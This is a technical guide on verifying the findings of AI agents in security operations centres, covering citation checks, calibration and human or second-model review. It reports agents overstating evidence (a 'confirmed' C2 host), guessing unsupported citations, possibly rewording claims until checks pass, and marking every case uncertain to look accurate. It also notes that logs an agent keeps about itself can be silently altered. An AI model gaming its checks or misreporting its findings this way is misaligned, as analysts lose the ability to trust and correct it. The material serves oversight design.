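| 5. The records together support the statement. | A failed login appears as evidence of a break-in. | A person or a separate model, with code for standard cases |

The second check catches citations that the agent added without reading the evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a system that verifies whether agents operating a computer have completed their tasks. The surrounding program rejects any citation that matches no executed call and attaches the real result to each valid one. A SOC can do the same with a record of tool calls such as AIDA's ledger. The record should contain exactly what the tool showed the model, because a shortened preview may have left out the field that the claim depends on.

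Sun and colleagues also distinguish observations of a computer's state from the agent's own account of what it did. The agent's account can suggest where to look, but it cannot establish that a requirement was met. In a SOC, this means the agent's earlier summary cannot be cited as evidence. Similarly, an alert establishes that a rule matched but not that the rule was right. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for SOC investigations, gives no credit for a finding that only repeats the alert.

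A case that Banstola and colleagues saw at the university SOC shows how a claim can pass the first four checks and fail the fifth. A rule had flagged a possible attack on a web server's database that used a function called REVERSE to hide itself. The agent relied on the rule and on VirusTotal, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. An analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself, which was a request for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. The alert was real and the agent had read it, but the alert did not support the claim of an attack.

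Code can handle some versions of the fifth check. For the claim "the attacker guessed the password", a program can require several failed logins followed by a successful one, all for the same account and from the same address. Most other claims require interpreting the records. SAURON sends these to a model that receives only the claim and the cited content, so the investigator's earlier reasoning cannot influence it.

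Sanayei and colleagues measured the effect of checking claims. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the full system had an F1 score of 0.96 on 860 test criteria. Turning off all claim checks lowered the score to 0.93 and cut the cost by 40%. Turning off only the separate model's check also lowered it to 0.93. Replacing the mechanical comparisons with the model made no difference, partly because claims about exact values were rare. The tests covered personal-assistant work, and a SOC report contains many more addresses, ports and times, so mechanical checks should matter more there. The separate model can also make mistakes, particularly if an attacker wrote some of the text it reads.

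### What to do with a claim that fails

If a claim fails a check, the program should remove it or mark it as unresolved, and record the reason. For example, when MEVINCE's model accepts an attack technique without a valid citation, the system changes the decision to an abstention and records what evidence is missing. Further checks on the complete report removed 25 wrong techniques and three correct ones across 55 malware reports.

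When a citation fails, the program can delete an invented identifier or a side remark. It should keep the claim and mark it as unresolved if the verdict depends on the claim or the claim is evidence against the verdict. Deleting a poorly cited objection would make the report look more certain than it should. The program also has to revisit the verdict. For example, if an agent closed an alert because of a scheduled backup and the citation for the backup fails, the alert should go to an analyst.

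The SOC can let the agent correct a rejected claim, as in SAURON, which returns rejected claims with a reason. It should limit the number of attempts and rerun all the checks each time, since a model may eventually reword the claim until it passes without finding new evidence.

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, regenerate the whole report instead. Their system splits an incident report into single claims and calculates the share that match the available evidence:

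faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

In DeepFaith, the model rewrites a report if too small a share of its claims is supported by evidence. The system reduced unsupported claims from 32% to 8% in a test network. But a threshold for the whole report can still let a serious error through. With a 90% threshold, a report with nineteen correct details and one false accusation would pass at 95%. DeepFaith also counts another model's estimate of the attack stage as evidence, so a claim can count as supported because it agrees with that model. A SOC should check each claim separately and trace it to a log record.

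### Asking for evidence is not enough

*Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow a prompt that requires them to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, avoid unsupported interpretation and state when the evidence is insufficient. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and a large Qwen3 model each wrote one report on a public Android dataset and one on a physical phone.

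The researchers split the six reports into 612 claims and found that the evidence supported 424 and did not support 163. Another four contradicted the evidence, four were overstated or incomplete, and 17 contained nothing to check. The unsupported claims made up 27% of the 595 that could be checked.

The researchers used the physical phone as a stress test because they had decided that none of its records justified a reportable finding. The models still produced 65 claims, 38 of them unsupported. A SOC agent could make the same mistake when there is little evidence behind an alert, so its report format should allow an empty list of findings. However, most of the unsupported claims, 125 of 163, came from the public dataset rather than the stress test.

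On that dataset, all three models included all 27 facts that the researchers expected in the report. Their citations were far less reliable:

| Model | Expected facts included | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27 of 27 | 168 of 189 |
| Qwen3 235B | 27 of 27 | 145 of 189 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 of 27 | 0 of 135 |

A test that only checked for the expected facts would have given every model a perfect score. A citation can be invalid because the model wrote a real identifier in the wrong form, which a program can often repair, or because it cited something outside the evidence, which leaves the claim without support.

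These were small or older models, and one report per case is little evidence of how they compare. The labels also depended on judgement. Two rounds of assessment agreed on 494 of the 612 claims, or 81%, and the researchers settled the rest. A SOC should expect its own reviewers to disagree about whether some records support a claim, even when every identifier is correct.

### Why a correct guess is not a finding

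In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined what models do when the link between a citation and a record is missing. They took 64 cases from the saved logs of AI agents working in a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had listed the inputs it was relying on, using short labels such as "in-3". GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to work out which record the agent had cited.

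In one case, the agent read a bill and paid the account number printed on it. The bill appeared in the log as act-01.result, but the agent cited "in-3", which a separate table matched to act-01.result. Sonnet named the bill as the cited record both with and without this table. Without the table, this was a sensible guess because the bill contained the right account number, but nothing in the evidence linked "in-3" to the bill.

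In 28 of the 64 cases, answering the question required the table. The results for those cases were as follows.

| Model | Table supplied? | Correctly declined to answer | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

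Without the table, Sonnet still correctly located the account number or other value in all 64 cases. Its mistake was to treat the record with the right value as the record that the agent had cited.

Of Sonnet's 26 guesses, 22 were right and four were wrong, but they all looked alike, so an analyst could not tell which four were wrong. The main purpose of a citation is to let the analyst repeat the reasoning from the evidence, and a guess does not allow that. In a SOC, guesses will also tend to fail when accuracy matters most. The most plausible source of a connection is usually the real one, but an intruder may try to make malicious activity look as though it came from an ordinary program.

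Agreement between models does not show that the evidence supports a claim. In 11 cases, Luna and Sonnet made the same correct but unsupported guess. A second model may confirm a guess because the answer is plausible, even if it has no additional evidence.

A SOC that uses the usual measure of accuracy, which counts only answers that match the full record, might also conclude that the table helps little. Over all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49. But it raised the number of answers that the supplied evidence justified, including correct refusals to answer, from 26 to 49.

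A simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table. It declined to answer when the link was missing. Even with the table, each model gave 15 unjustified answers, so the SOC should leave this lookup to code. The cases came from only 13 banking tasks, and both models ran without extended reasoning. Stronger settings might reduce the errors, but they can't supply a link that is missing from the evidence.

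### A command-and-control report, claim by claim

The university SOC's investigation of rt-guard.com, described in the first section, is a good example for applying the checks. The agent concluded that a device was probably communicating with a command-and-control server, which an attacker uses to send instructions to infected machines. Banstola and colleagues published log results that were cut off after the first row. The agent's report contained the query results, so a claim that lacks support below may have been supported by the full logs.

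The published times fit together as follows. The two connection records do not state a time zone, but UTC is the only plausible reading.

| Time (UTC) | Source | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 19:22:11 | Alert | First sighting of traffic from a campus address to 100.25.116.109, port 443 |
| 19:23:15 | Splunk | Connection from the campus address to the same server, port 80 |
| 19:23:35 | Address-lease log | The device at the internal address (14:23:35 EST in the original) |
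| 19:25:54 | Sentinel | Connection from the internal address, through the campus address, to the same server, port 443 |

**"The internal host contacted the external address."** The Sentinel row and the lease row support this claim for the connection at 19:25:54, provided that the lease lasted at least 139 seconds after the time in the lease row. They do not yet establish it for the traffic that raised the alert. The lease row is 84 seconds later than the alert's first-seen time. The same device probably had the address all along if the row records a renewal, but another device may have had it before if the row records a new lease. The agent should retrieve the previous lease to check. It also needs the Sentinel record for 19:22:11, because several devices may share the campus's public address.

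The claim says the connection was "over TLS", the encryption that secure websites use, normally on port 443. The Sentinel row supports a connection to that port but does not show whether the traffic was encrypted. The displayed Splunk row shows port 80, which normally carries unencrypted web traffic. The two rows have different times and probably describe different connections, so the Splunk row doesn't refute the claim. It still belongs in the field for contrary evidence, and the report should not cite it as evidence of TLS.

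**"The destination domain is rt-guard.com."** The connection rows contain only an IP address. The alert and VirusTotal link that address to the domain, but one address can serve many domains. A record of the device looking up rt-guard.com just before the connection, or a connection record that contains the server's name, would be much better evidence.

The agent's report referred to "a confirmed SteamCleanup C2 host." On VirusTotal, 17 of 95 scanners (18%) flagged the domain and none flagged the address. These results are a good reason for suspicion but not confirmation, and the scanners may not have reached their verdicts independently. In the published evidence, the name SteamCleanup appears only in the alert, so the agent repeated part of what it was supposed to check. It wrote "confirmed" even though its prompt had told it to avoid relying too heavily on VirusTotal.

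**"Repeated TLS sessions indicate malicious beaconing."** Beaconing is contact at regular intervals, which malware uses to get instructions. The published rows show two connections, 159 seconds apart and on different ports. Two connections give only one interval, which cannot show a regular pattern. With the full logs, a program could count the connections and measure the intervals. Even a regular pattern would not prove malice, because ordinary software also checks for updates on a schedule.

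The claim "The host is likely compromised" is inferred from the other claims, so any gaps in their evidence also apply to it. The agent should find out which program made the connections before recommending isolation, unless the host is important enough to isolate as a precaution.

The directory also supports the claim that the device belongs to a named person, but it does not show who was using it at the time.

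With these corrections, the published records would support a report like this: "A device registered to this user connected to 100.25.116.109 on port 443 at 19:25:54 UTC, assuming its address lease was still active. The alert links that address to rt-guard.com, which 17 of 95 scanners flag as malicious, though none flag the address itself. I have not established which device raised the alert at 19:22:11, whether the contacts were regular, or which program made them." An analyst should still escalate the case, but would know which searches to run next.

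### Missing and false records

A report can correctly cite a log record for every claim and still omit an important event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented company whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed, and each entry contains a hash of the previous one. All the checks succeed, but the log contains three emails, while the company's mail gateway separately logged four from the same account. The signatures and hashes protect the entries in the log but cannot reveal an event that was never logged.

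Some claims are much harder to support than to refute. One email sent without the required approval disproves "a person approved every email", as long as the log of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the company needs an independent record that would show any unapproved email. Similarly, if a SOC agent claims that an intruder reached only one server, that server's logs are not enough to support the claim. The agent also needs adequate logs from the other servers, and the coverage table shows whether it has them.

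Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers removed or invented entries in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside the software revealed all of them. This is another reason to let the search tools keep the query log, and to compare important server records with those from the network.

A program can also list the records the agent retrieved but did not cite, starting with those that involve the same host and time. In an investigation like the one at the university SOC, this list could alert an analyst to the connection on port 80 if the report had omitted it. It would not help with records the agent never retrieved.

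A citation also doesn't show that a record is genuine. An intruder who controls a server may be able to write false entries before the server sends its logs to the SIEM. A hash computed on arrival would not reveal this, because it can only show whether an entry changed afterwards. If a server's log contains no outgoing connections but the firewall recorded several, the agent should cite both logs and mark the claim as unresolved.

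## Reporting uncertainty to the analyst

The records may not show whether an attack took place, even if every claim in the report has a valid citation. In that case, the agent has to tell the analyst how sure it is and why. A label such as "high confidence" or a score of 0.9 is a poor way to do this unless the SOC has defined what it means and compared it with past results.

### Likelihood, evidence and stakes

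Suppose two alerts both have a risk score of 60 out of 100. One concerns a spare test laptop that is almost certainly infected. The other concerns a domain controller whose login records are missing, where an attack is unlikely but would be disastrous. The laptop can wait until the afternoon, while someone should start looking for the missing login records now. The score hides this difference because it mixes three things that the agent should report separately:

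- Likelihood: how probable it is that the alert comes from an attack.
- Evidence quality: how complete and reliable the records behind that estimate are.
- Stakes: what the organisation could lose if the verdict is wrong.

Evidence quality indicates how much the estimate could still change. A likelihood of 30% after a full set of searches will probably stay near 30%. If the login log is still missing, a 30% estimate could become 2% or 95% when the log arrives.

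Models seem to be worse at judging urgency than at recognising attacks. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, gave eight models 178 alerts that people had already labelled. Several models caught most of the real attacks but rated far too many alerts as severe when assigning priorities from low to critical. A program can use the organisation's inventory to fill in much of what determines the stakes, as with approval requests.

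### Five ways to express a verdict

| Form | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Two verdicts, "attack" or "harmless" | Forces a decision and is easy to score | Hides guesses |
| A third verdict, "uncertain" | Lets the agent admit that the evidence is insufficient | Can send nearly all the work back to people |
| A number | The SOC can compare it with a cost threshold and check it against results | Looks precise even when nothing supports it |
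| A verbal scale | Quick to read | Readers interpret the words differently unless the SOC defines them |
| A list of unanswered questions | Shows the analyst what to do next | Gives no way to rank alerts |

These forms work best together. The best-known model for the verbal scale is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, also known as ICD 203. It ties each term to a range of probabilities:

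| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could confuse "high confidence" with "very likely".

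A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, who has worked on thousands of assessments, reports that very few used the scale and argues that its divisions are too fine. For closing alerts, though, the lowest division is too coarse, because "almost no chance" covers probabilities up to 5%, while the earlier cost example put the limit at 0.05%. A SOC should add a frequency at this end of the scale, such as "fewer than 1 in 2,000".

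Confidence levels need definitions too. According to the National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies used them inconsistently because the directive never defined them. A SOC can define evidence quality with checks that ordinary code performs. For example, quality could be high if every required search ran on complete logs, medium if one required record is missing or incomplete, and low if several required records are missing or incomplete, or if the verdict depends on an assumption.

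### Comparing stated confidence with results

Measuring an agent's calibration requires past cases with known answers. If the agent is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The table shows 200 invented verdicts.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | +20 points | 0.250 |
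| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | +5 points | 0.230 |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | −5 points | 0.250 |
| All | 200 | 131 | 65.5% | | 0.244 |

The gap is the stated confidence minus the share that proved right, so the agent is badly overconfident in the top row. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each by its number of verdicts:

ECE = (100 × 0.20 + 60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.125

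The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. For the top row it is

(70 × (0.9 − 1)² + 30 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 100 = (0.7 + 24.3) / 100 = 0.25

If an agent states 90% confidence in each of a set of verdicts and 70% of them are correct, its Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. Stating 50% for every verdict would give the same score, so by this measure the 90% figure is no more useful to the analyst than 50% would be. Stating 70% would give a score of 0.21.

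*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) uses another measure that suits a SOC, the "false trust" rate. This is the share of all outputs that are wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. Here it is 30 of 200, or 15%.

Good calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful. If the agent stated its overall accuracy, 65.5%, as its confidence in every verdict, its ECE would be zero, but the analyst could not tell which verdicts to doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models in general. Averages can also hide the most important errors. If 1% of alerts come from attacks, an agent that closes every alert with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated but misses every attack. A SOC should therefore calculate these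 figures separately for closed and escalated alerts.

### Recalibrating on past cases

The simplest correction is to replace each stated confidence with the share of verdicts at that confidence that proved right. The analyst would then see 70% where the agent wrote 90%. In the example, this lowers the overall Brier score from 0.244 to 0.223. Stating 65.5% for every verdict would score 0.226, so even the corrected numbers barely separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

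With many different confidence values, a program can fit a curve instead. Platt scaling, a common method, turns a stated probability *p* into a corrected probability *q* as follows:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* · log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The program sets *a* and *b* to fit past results as closely as possible. The SOC should test the correction on later cases, because it will always look good on the cases used to fit it.

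Recalibration needs many cases. If the agent is right in 70 of 100 cases, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 60% to 78%. Checking closed alerts takes far more. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of closed alerts are attacks, analysts would have to review about 6,000 of them and find no attacks, which would take 1,500 hours at 15 minutes each. Repeated alerts from the same attack add less information than the same number of independent alerts. The 1,114 attack alerts in Illinois, for example, came from three attacks.

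Staged attacks provide more test cases but make attacks look too common. Suppose half the test cases are attacks, but only one in a thousand cases in the real queue is. A stated probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the test. Multiplying by the real odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) uses this example to explain why a score of 0.9 on balanced data is a poor guide to the probability of an attack in a real queue.

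Recalibration can also fail on unfamiliar attacks. In one experiment, ModernBERT, a small language model, was trained and recalibrated on web attacks, with one kind left out at a time. One omitted kind was path traversal, in which an attacker requests files outside the folders that a website should serve. Across ten training runs, the model gave 37–60% of these attacks a probability below 5% of being malicious, although it escalated at least 98.4% of the familiar attacks. Good calibration on familiar attacks therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on new types, so the agent should tell the analyst when a case has few precedents.

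### How well calibrated the models are

In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) asked three language models to classify 1,500 emails as phishing or legitimate and to state their confidence. They also tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability but no text.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.7% | 0.170 | 0.159 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.9% | 0.176 | 0.162 |
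| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | 0.201 | 0.183 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 0.232 | 0.218 |

All four models did better than the Brier score of 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, but their probabilities were off by 16 to 22 percentage points on average. The models were given only details such as the sender, subject and number of spelling errors, and nobody documented how the emails were labeled. Each model ran only once, so the small difference between Jev and Nemotron may be due to chance.

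The best evidence from real alerts comes from the security company CrowdStrike. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason about a Windows alert and then label it malicious or benign. A model's internal probability for its label is a common measure of confidence, but here it was almost always close to 1, whether the label was right or wrong. The model had already stated its conclusion in its reasoning before it wrote the label.

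A second model was therefore trained to read the alert, the reasoning and the label, and estimate the chance that the label was right. Without this training, its scores clustered near 0.73, and no useful threshold could separate correct labels from incorrect ones. With it, the system could confidently label 64.8% of benign alerts, compared with 21.8% for a model that gave a label without reasoning.

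However, the scores soon became less reliable. The researchers used two weeks of data to set the threshold so that 98% of the alerts closed would be benign. In the following week, only 90.8% were. For the simpler model, the share fell by just 0.6 points. A SOC that closes alerts automatically needs to check calibration continually. It may also struggle to copy the method, which used 388,336 labelled alerts for training.

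Older results also show poor calibration. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, had GPT-4o extract facts from long threat reports. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.25 for identifying attack campaigns, and extra training on such reports raised it to 0.48. Stronger models can have this problem too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

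*Scalable Delphi* (2026) is a counterexample. Models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on a cybersecurity benchmark, and their ECE was only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. They were given the other agents' success rates, so the task was much easier than judging their own answers. This suggests giving a SOC agent the results of similar past cases before it estimates a likelihood.

### Agreement between runs

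Another way to measure uncertainty is to run the agent several times and see whether it reaches the same verdict. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions and concluded that agreement is a weak sign that an answer is correct. For medical questions, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that a measure of agreement in meaning was the best of several signs of uncertainty, though it requires several answers to each question.

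Agreement between repeated runs of an agent is more useful for deciding when to involve a person than for choosing the verdict. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites a study in which majority voting improved multi-step agents by at most two percentage points, while variation between runs still helped identify unreliable answers. Voting helps little because an agent that goes wrong early tends to build on the mistake.

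In the alert decisions that Tsegai and colleagues published, their Self-Consistency strategy, which uses majority voting, still missed more than half of the attack alerts. Agreement among all five of their simpler strategies was more informative. Of the 905 alerts that all five closed, only 2.9% came from attacks. If a SOC had escalated every alert that at least one of the five escalated, it would have caught 88% of attack alerts and sent analysts 27% of the sample. However, running all five would use more than 13 times as many tokens as running only the one that uses the fewest, and agents can still be wrong when they all agree.

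### Making "uncertain" useful

An agent can avoid mistakes by calling every difficult case uncertain, which can make its results look good. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), a method for predicting premature birth could return one outcome or both. Its answers included the true outcome nearly 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them listed both outcomes. In the Oslo experiment, GPT-5-mini similarly marked every harmless run uncertain. ODNI tells its analysts not to reduce their risk of being wrong by avoiding difficult judgements.

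A SOC should therefore report the share of uncertain verdicts next to the accuracy of the remaining verdicts. It also has to count the cost of human review and the analysts' own mistakes, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) recommends. If analysts miss one attack in five, the 0.05% limit for closing an alert rises to 0.0625%, because each review prevents less harm. Analysts may also miss more attacks if they receive many more alerts.

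The word "uncertain" on its own leaves the analyst to start again. Each uncertain verdict should name the missing evidence, the query or person that could supply it, and the answer that would change the verdict:

| Missing evidence | Where to get it | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a transfer at 02:10 was a backup | The storage administrator on call | A matching backup job would allow the agent to close the alert. If there was no job, the transfer is probably data theft. |
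| Which program contacted a suspicious server | The process log, due in 15 minutes | A known updater would make an attack much less likely. An unknown program would justify isolating the machine. |
| Who logged in to an old server in May | Nobody, because the SIEM has deleted the records | No search can settle this. The server's owner has to decide whether the stakes justify rebuilding it. |

The program should reject an uncertain verdict if the agent can still run the query it names within its budget. If a log hasn't arrived yet, the agent should wait for it and search again unless a delay would be too risky. The agent should leave a question out of the report if no realistic answer would change the verdict. The SOC should also track how often the suggested step resolves the case, because an agent could fill in the report's fields without helping the analyst.

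### How people respond to displayed confidence

There is little research on how SOC analysts use such information. In Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation. They saw four alerts with each of four displays:

- a bar showing the AI's confidence
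- a written reason of two or three sentences
- a counterfactual, which explains what would have changed the recommendation
- a confidence bar with a written reason that the participant could open

| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
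| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Bar with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

The bar alone did worst, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. The difference between the two best displays was not statistically significant, and each percentage comes from only 96 decisions. The study had no comparison condition without an explanation. The results also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they cannot show which display best helps people catch its mistakes.

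*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) found that simulated analysts missed more attacks when they were shown uncorrected confidence. This result largely follows from the simulation's assumption that analysts escalate an alert only at 70% or above when they see this confidence, compared with 50% when they see none. The paper describes studies with real analysts as scarce and proposes a design for one.

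### An alert summary on one screen

In this invented example, an agent reports on an employee's email account:

> This is a confirmed compromise (97% confidence). An attacker stole the user's password and logged in from Madrid at 08:47, 35 minutes after the user logged in from Oslo. The attacker then created a forwarding rule to steal invoices. The account needs to be disabled immediately.

The logs show two logins and a new forwarding rule. They don't show a stolen password or who created the rule, and the 97% has no stated basis. A better summary would look like this:

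| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Escalate as a possible account takeover. |
| Likelihood | Likely, about 70%. Of 20 past cases with the same findings, 14 were attacks. |
| Evidence quality | Medium. All searches ran, but the Madrid login record has no device identifier. |
| Stakes | High. The user can approve supplier payments, and the next payment run is at 12:00 UTC. |
| Reasons for | Logins from Oslo at 08:12 and Madrid at 08:47, about 2,400 km apart (signin/5521 and signin/5560). At 08:55 a new rule began forwarding messages about invoices to an outside address (mailbox/310). |
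| Reasons against | Someone approved both logins on the user's registered phone (mfa/771 and mfa/779). The company's remote-access service sometimes routes traffic through Madrid (network-guide/12). |
| Not known | Whether the Madrid login came from the user's laptop, and who created the rule. |
| Next step | Call the user on the number in the staff directory and ask about the Madrid login and the rule. |
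| What would change the verdict | If the user made both the login and the rule, an attack is unlikely. If the user made neither, treat the account as compromised, end its sessions, disable it and remove the rule. |

The analyst should call because an intruder may be reading the user's email. If nobody answers, the program can end the sessions as a precaution. The analyst can also see from the count of past cases how rough the 70% is. With only 20 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

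## Human and model review of the agent's findings

A clear summary with accurate citations can still lead to a wrong decision if nobody checks it. Analysts don't have time to check everything an agent produces, so a SOC has to decide which findings a person reviews, what a second model can usefully check, and how to stop reviewers from approving whatever the agent writes.

### Who reviews what, and when

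A person can review every finding before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or review only findings that meet a stated condition. Reviewing beforehand can prevent harm, but every case has to wait. Reviewing afterwards avoids that delay, but if the agent missed an intrusion, the intruder may stay in the network until someone notices. Reviewing only findings that meet a condition takes the least time, but it misses any error the conditions don't anticipate.

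Most SOCs will need a mixture. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alerts a day, escalates 180 and closes 820, which is roughly the proportion that AIDA escalated. One reasonable arrangement, with illustrative numbers, would be:

| What the agent produces | Cases a day | Reviewer and timing | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 180 | An analyst, before the final verdict | 180 × 10 minutes = 30 hours |
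| Proposed disruptive actions | 20 | The on-duty analyst, before the action, or straight afterwards if the SOC has preapproved it | 20 × 5 minutes = 1.7 hours |
| Closures that meet an exception | 40 | An analyst, before the ticket closes | 40 × 10 minutes = 6.7 hours |
| A random sample of other closures | 40 | An experienced analyst who can't see the agent's verdict, within a day | 40 × 15 minutes = 10 hours |

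The total is about 48 hours, or six eight-hour shifts. Investigating all 1,000 alerts by hand at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours. Even spending five minutes on every closure would take 68 hours.

The exceptions should be conditions that code can test, such as the involvement of an administrator's account, an alert type the agent has rarely handled, or a disagreement between the agent and a reviewing model. The random sample is necessary because it can reveal errors that nobody thought to write a condition for.

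The reviewer's experience also matters. Some practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, but others thought LLMs were most helpful for junior staff. The university SOC gave its agent only to analysts whom managers considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months.

### Recording who decided

A security chief in the same interviews asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" and listed the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief and the vendor as possible answers. Participants also said analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI system.

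At the university SOC, the analyst who closes a ticket signs the report. Banstola and colleagues found that in 35 of 108 tickets the signed text was the agent's draft, word for word. The text of such a report doesn't show whether the analyst checked the evidence or just pasted the draft. The ticket should therefore record:

- the agent's original verdict, and the versions of the model and prompt that produced it
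- the records that the reviewer opened before deciding
- the reviewer's name, verdict and reason for any change
- for an alert that closed without review, the name of the person who approved the rule that allowed it.

Without the last entry, nobody is clearly responsible for most of the agent's decisions.

### Slack's investigation service

Slack's security engineers use a second model to review findings before people see them. *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* reports that the investigation service began in May 2025 as a 300-word prompt. The prototype produced some excellent investigations but sometimes jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling the model to question its evidence had mixed success, so the engineers split the work into separate model calls, each with one task and a fixed output format, and made questioning the evidence one of those tasks.

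The service has three kinds of agent. A Director plans the investigation and asks questions. Four Experts answer them from their own data sources, which cover access and logins, cloud infrastructure, source code and configuration, and threat intelligence. A Critic then judges the Experts' findings.

An investigation goes through three phases:

1. In discovery, the Director sends each question to all four Experts, so that the investigation covers every data source.
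2. In trace, the Director picks one Expert at a time, having learned which of them can find something relevant.
3. In the concluding phase, the Director has enough information and the service produces the final report.

After each round, the Director decides whether to stay in the current phase or move on. The service does not limit the number of rounds, so a SOC that copies it should add a query budget. Slack uses cheap models for the Experts, which read the most data, a mid-priced one for the Critic and an expensive one for the Director.

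Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* explains how the agents share what they learn. The Director keeps a journal of decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses, and can give each entry a priority and citations. Every agent receives the journal in its prompt. Apart from the journal, only the Critic's review and timeline are carried over from earlier rounds, because a full message history would be expensive and could make the agents slow to respond to new information.

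Slack's staff can watch an investigation live on a dashboard and open any model call. On-call engineers now supervise investigations instead of gathering the evidence themselves.

### The Critic's scores

The Critic receives a summary of all the findings from a round. Its four tools let it read the arguments of any query, read the result, see which tools a particular Expert had, and list the tools of all the Experts. It can therefore check whether a cited result supports a finding, whether the query made sense, and whether the Director gave a question to an Expert that lacked the tools to answer it.

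The Critic gives each finding a score between 0 and 1. Slack has published the distribution for 170,000 findings:

| Score | Label | Criterion | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources support it and nothing contradicts it | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One source corroborates it | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | The evidence is mixed | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | The evidence is poor | 10.4% |
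| 0–0.29 | Misguided | There is no evidence, or the Expert misread it | 15.4% |

The last two rows add up to 25.8%, or about 44,000 findings below the threshold for "plausible".

In a separate step, the Critic builds a timeline from its latest review, the previous timeline and the Director's journal. It includes only events with credible citations, merges duplicates and uses the better-supported time when two sources conflict. It also lists up to three important gaps and scores the timeline as a whole.

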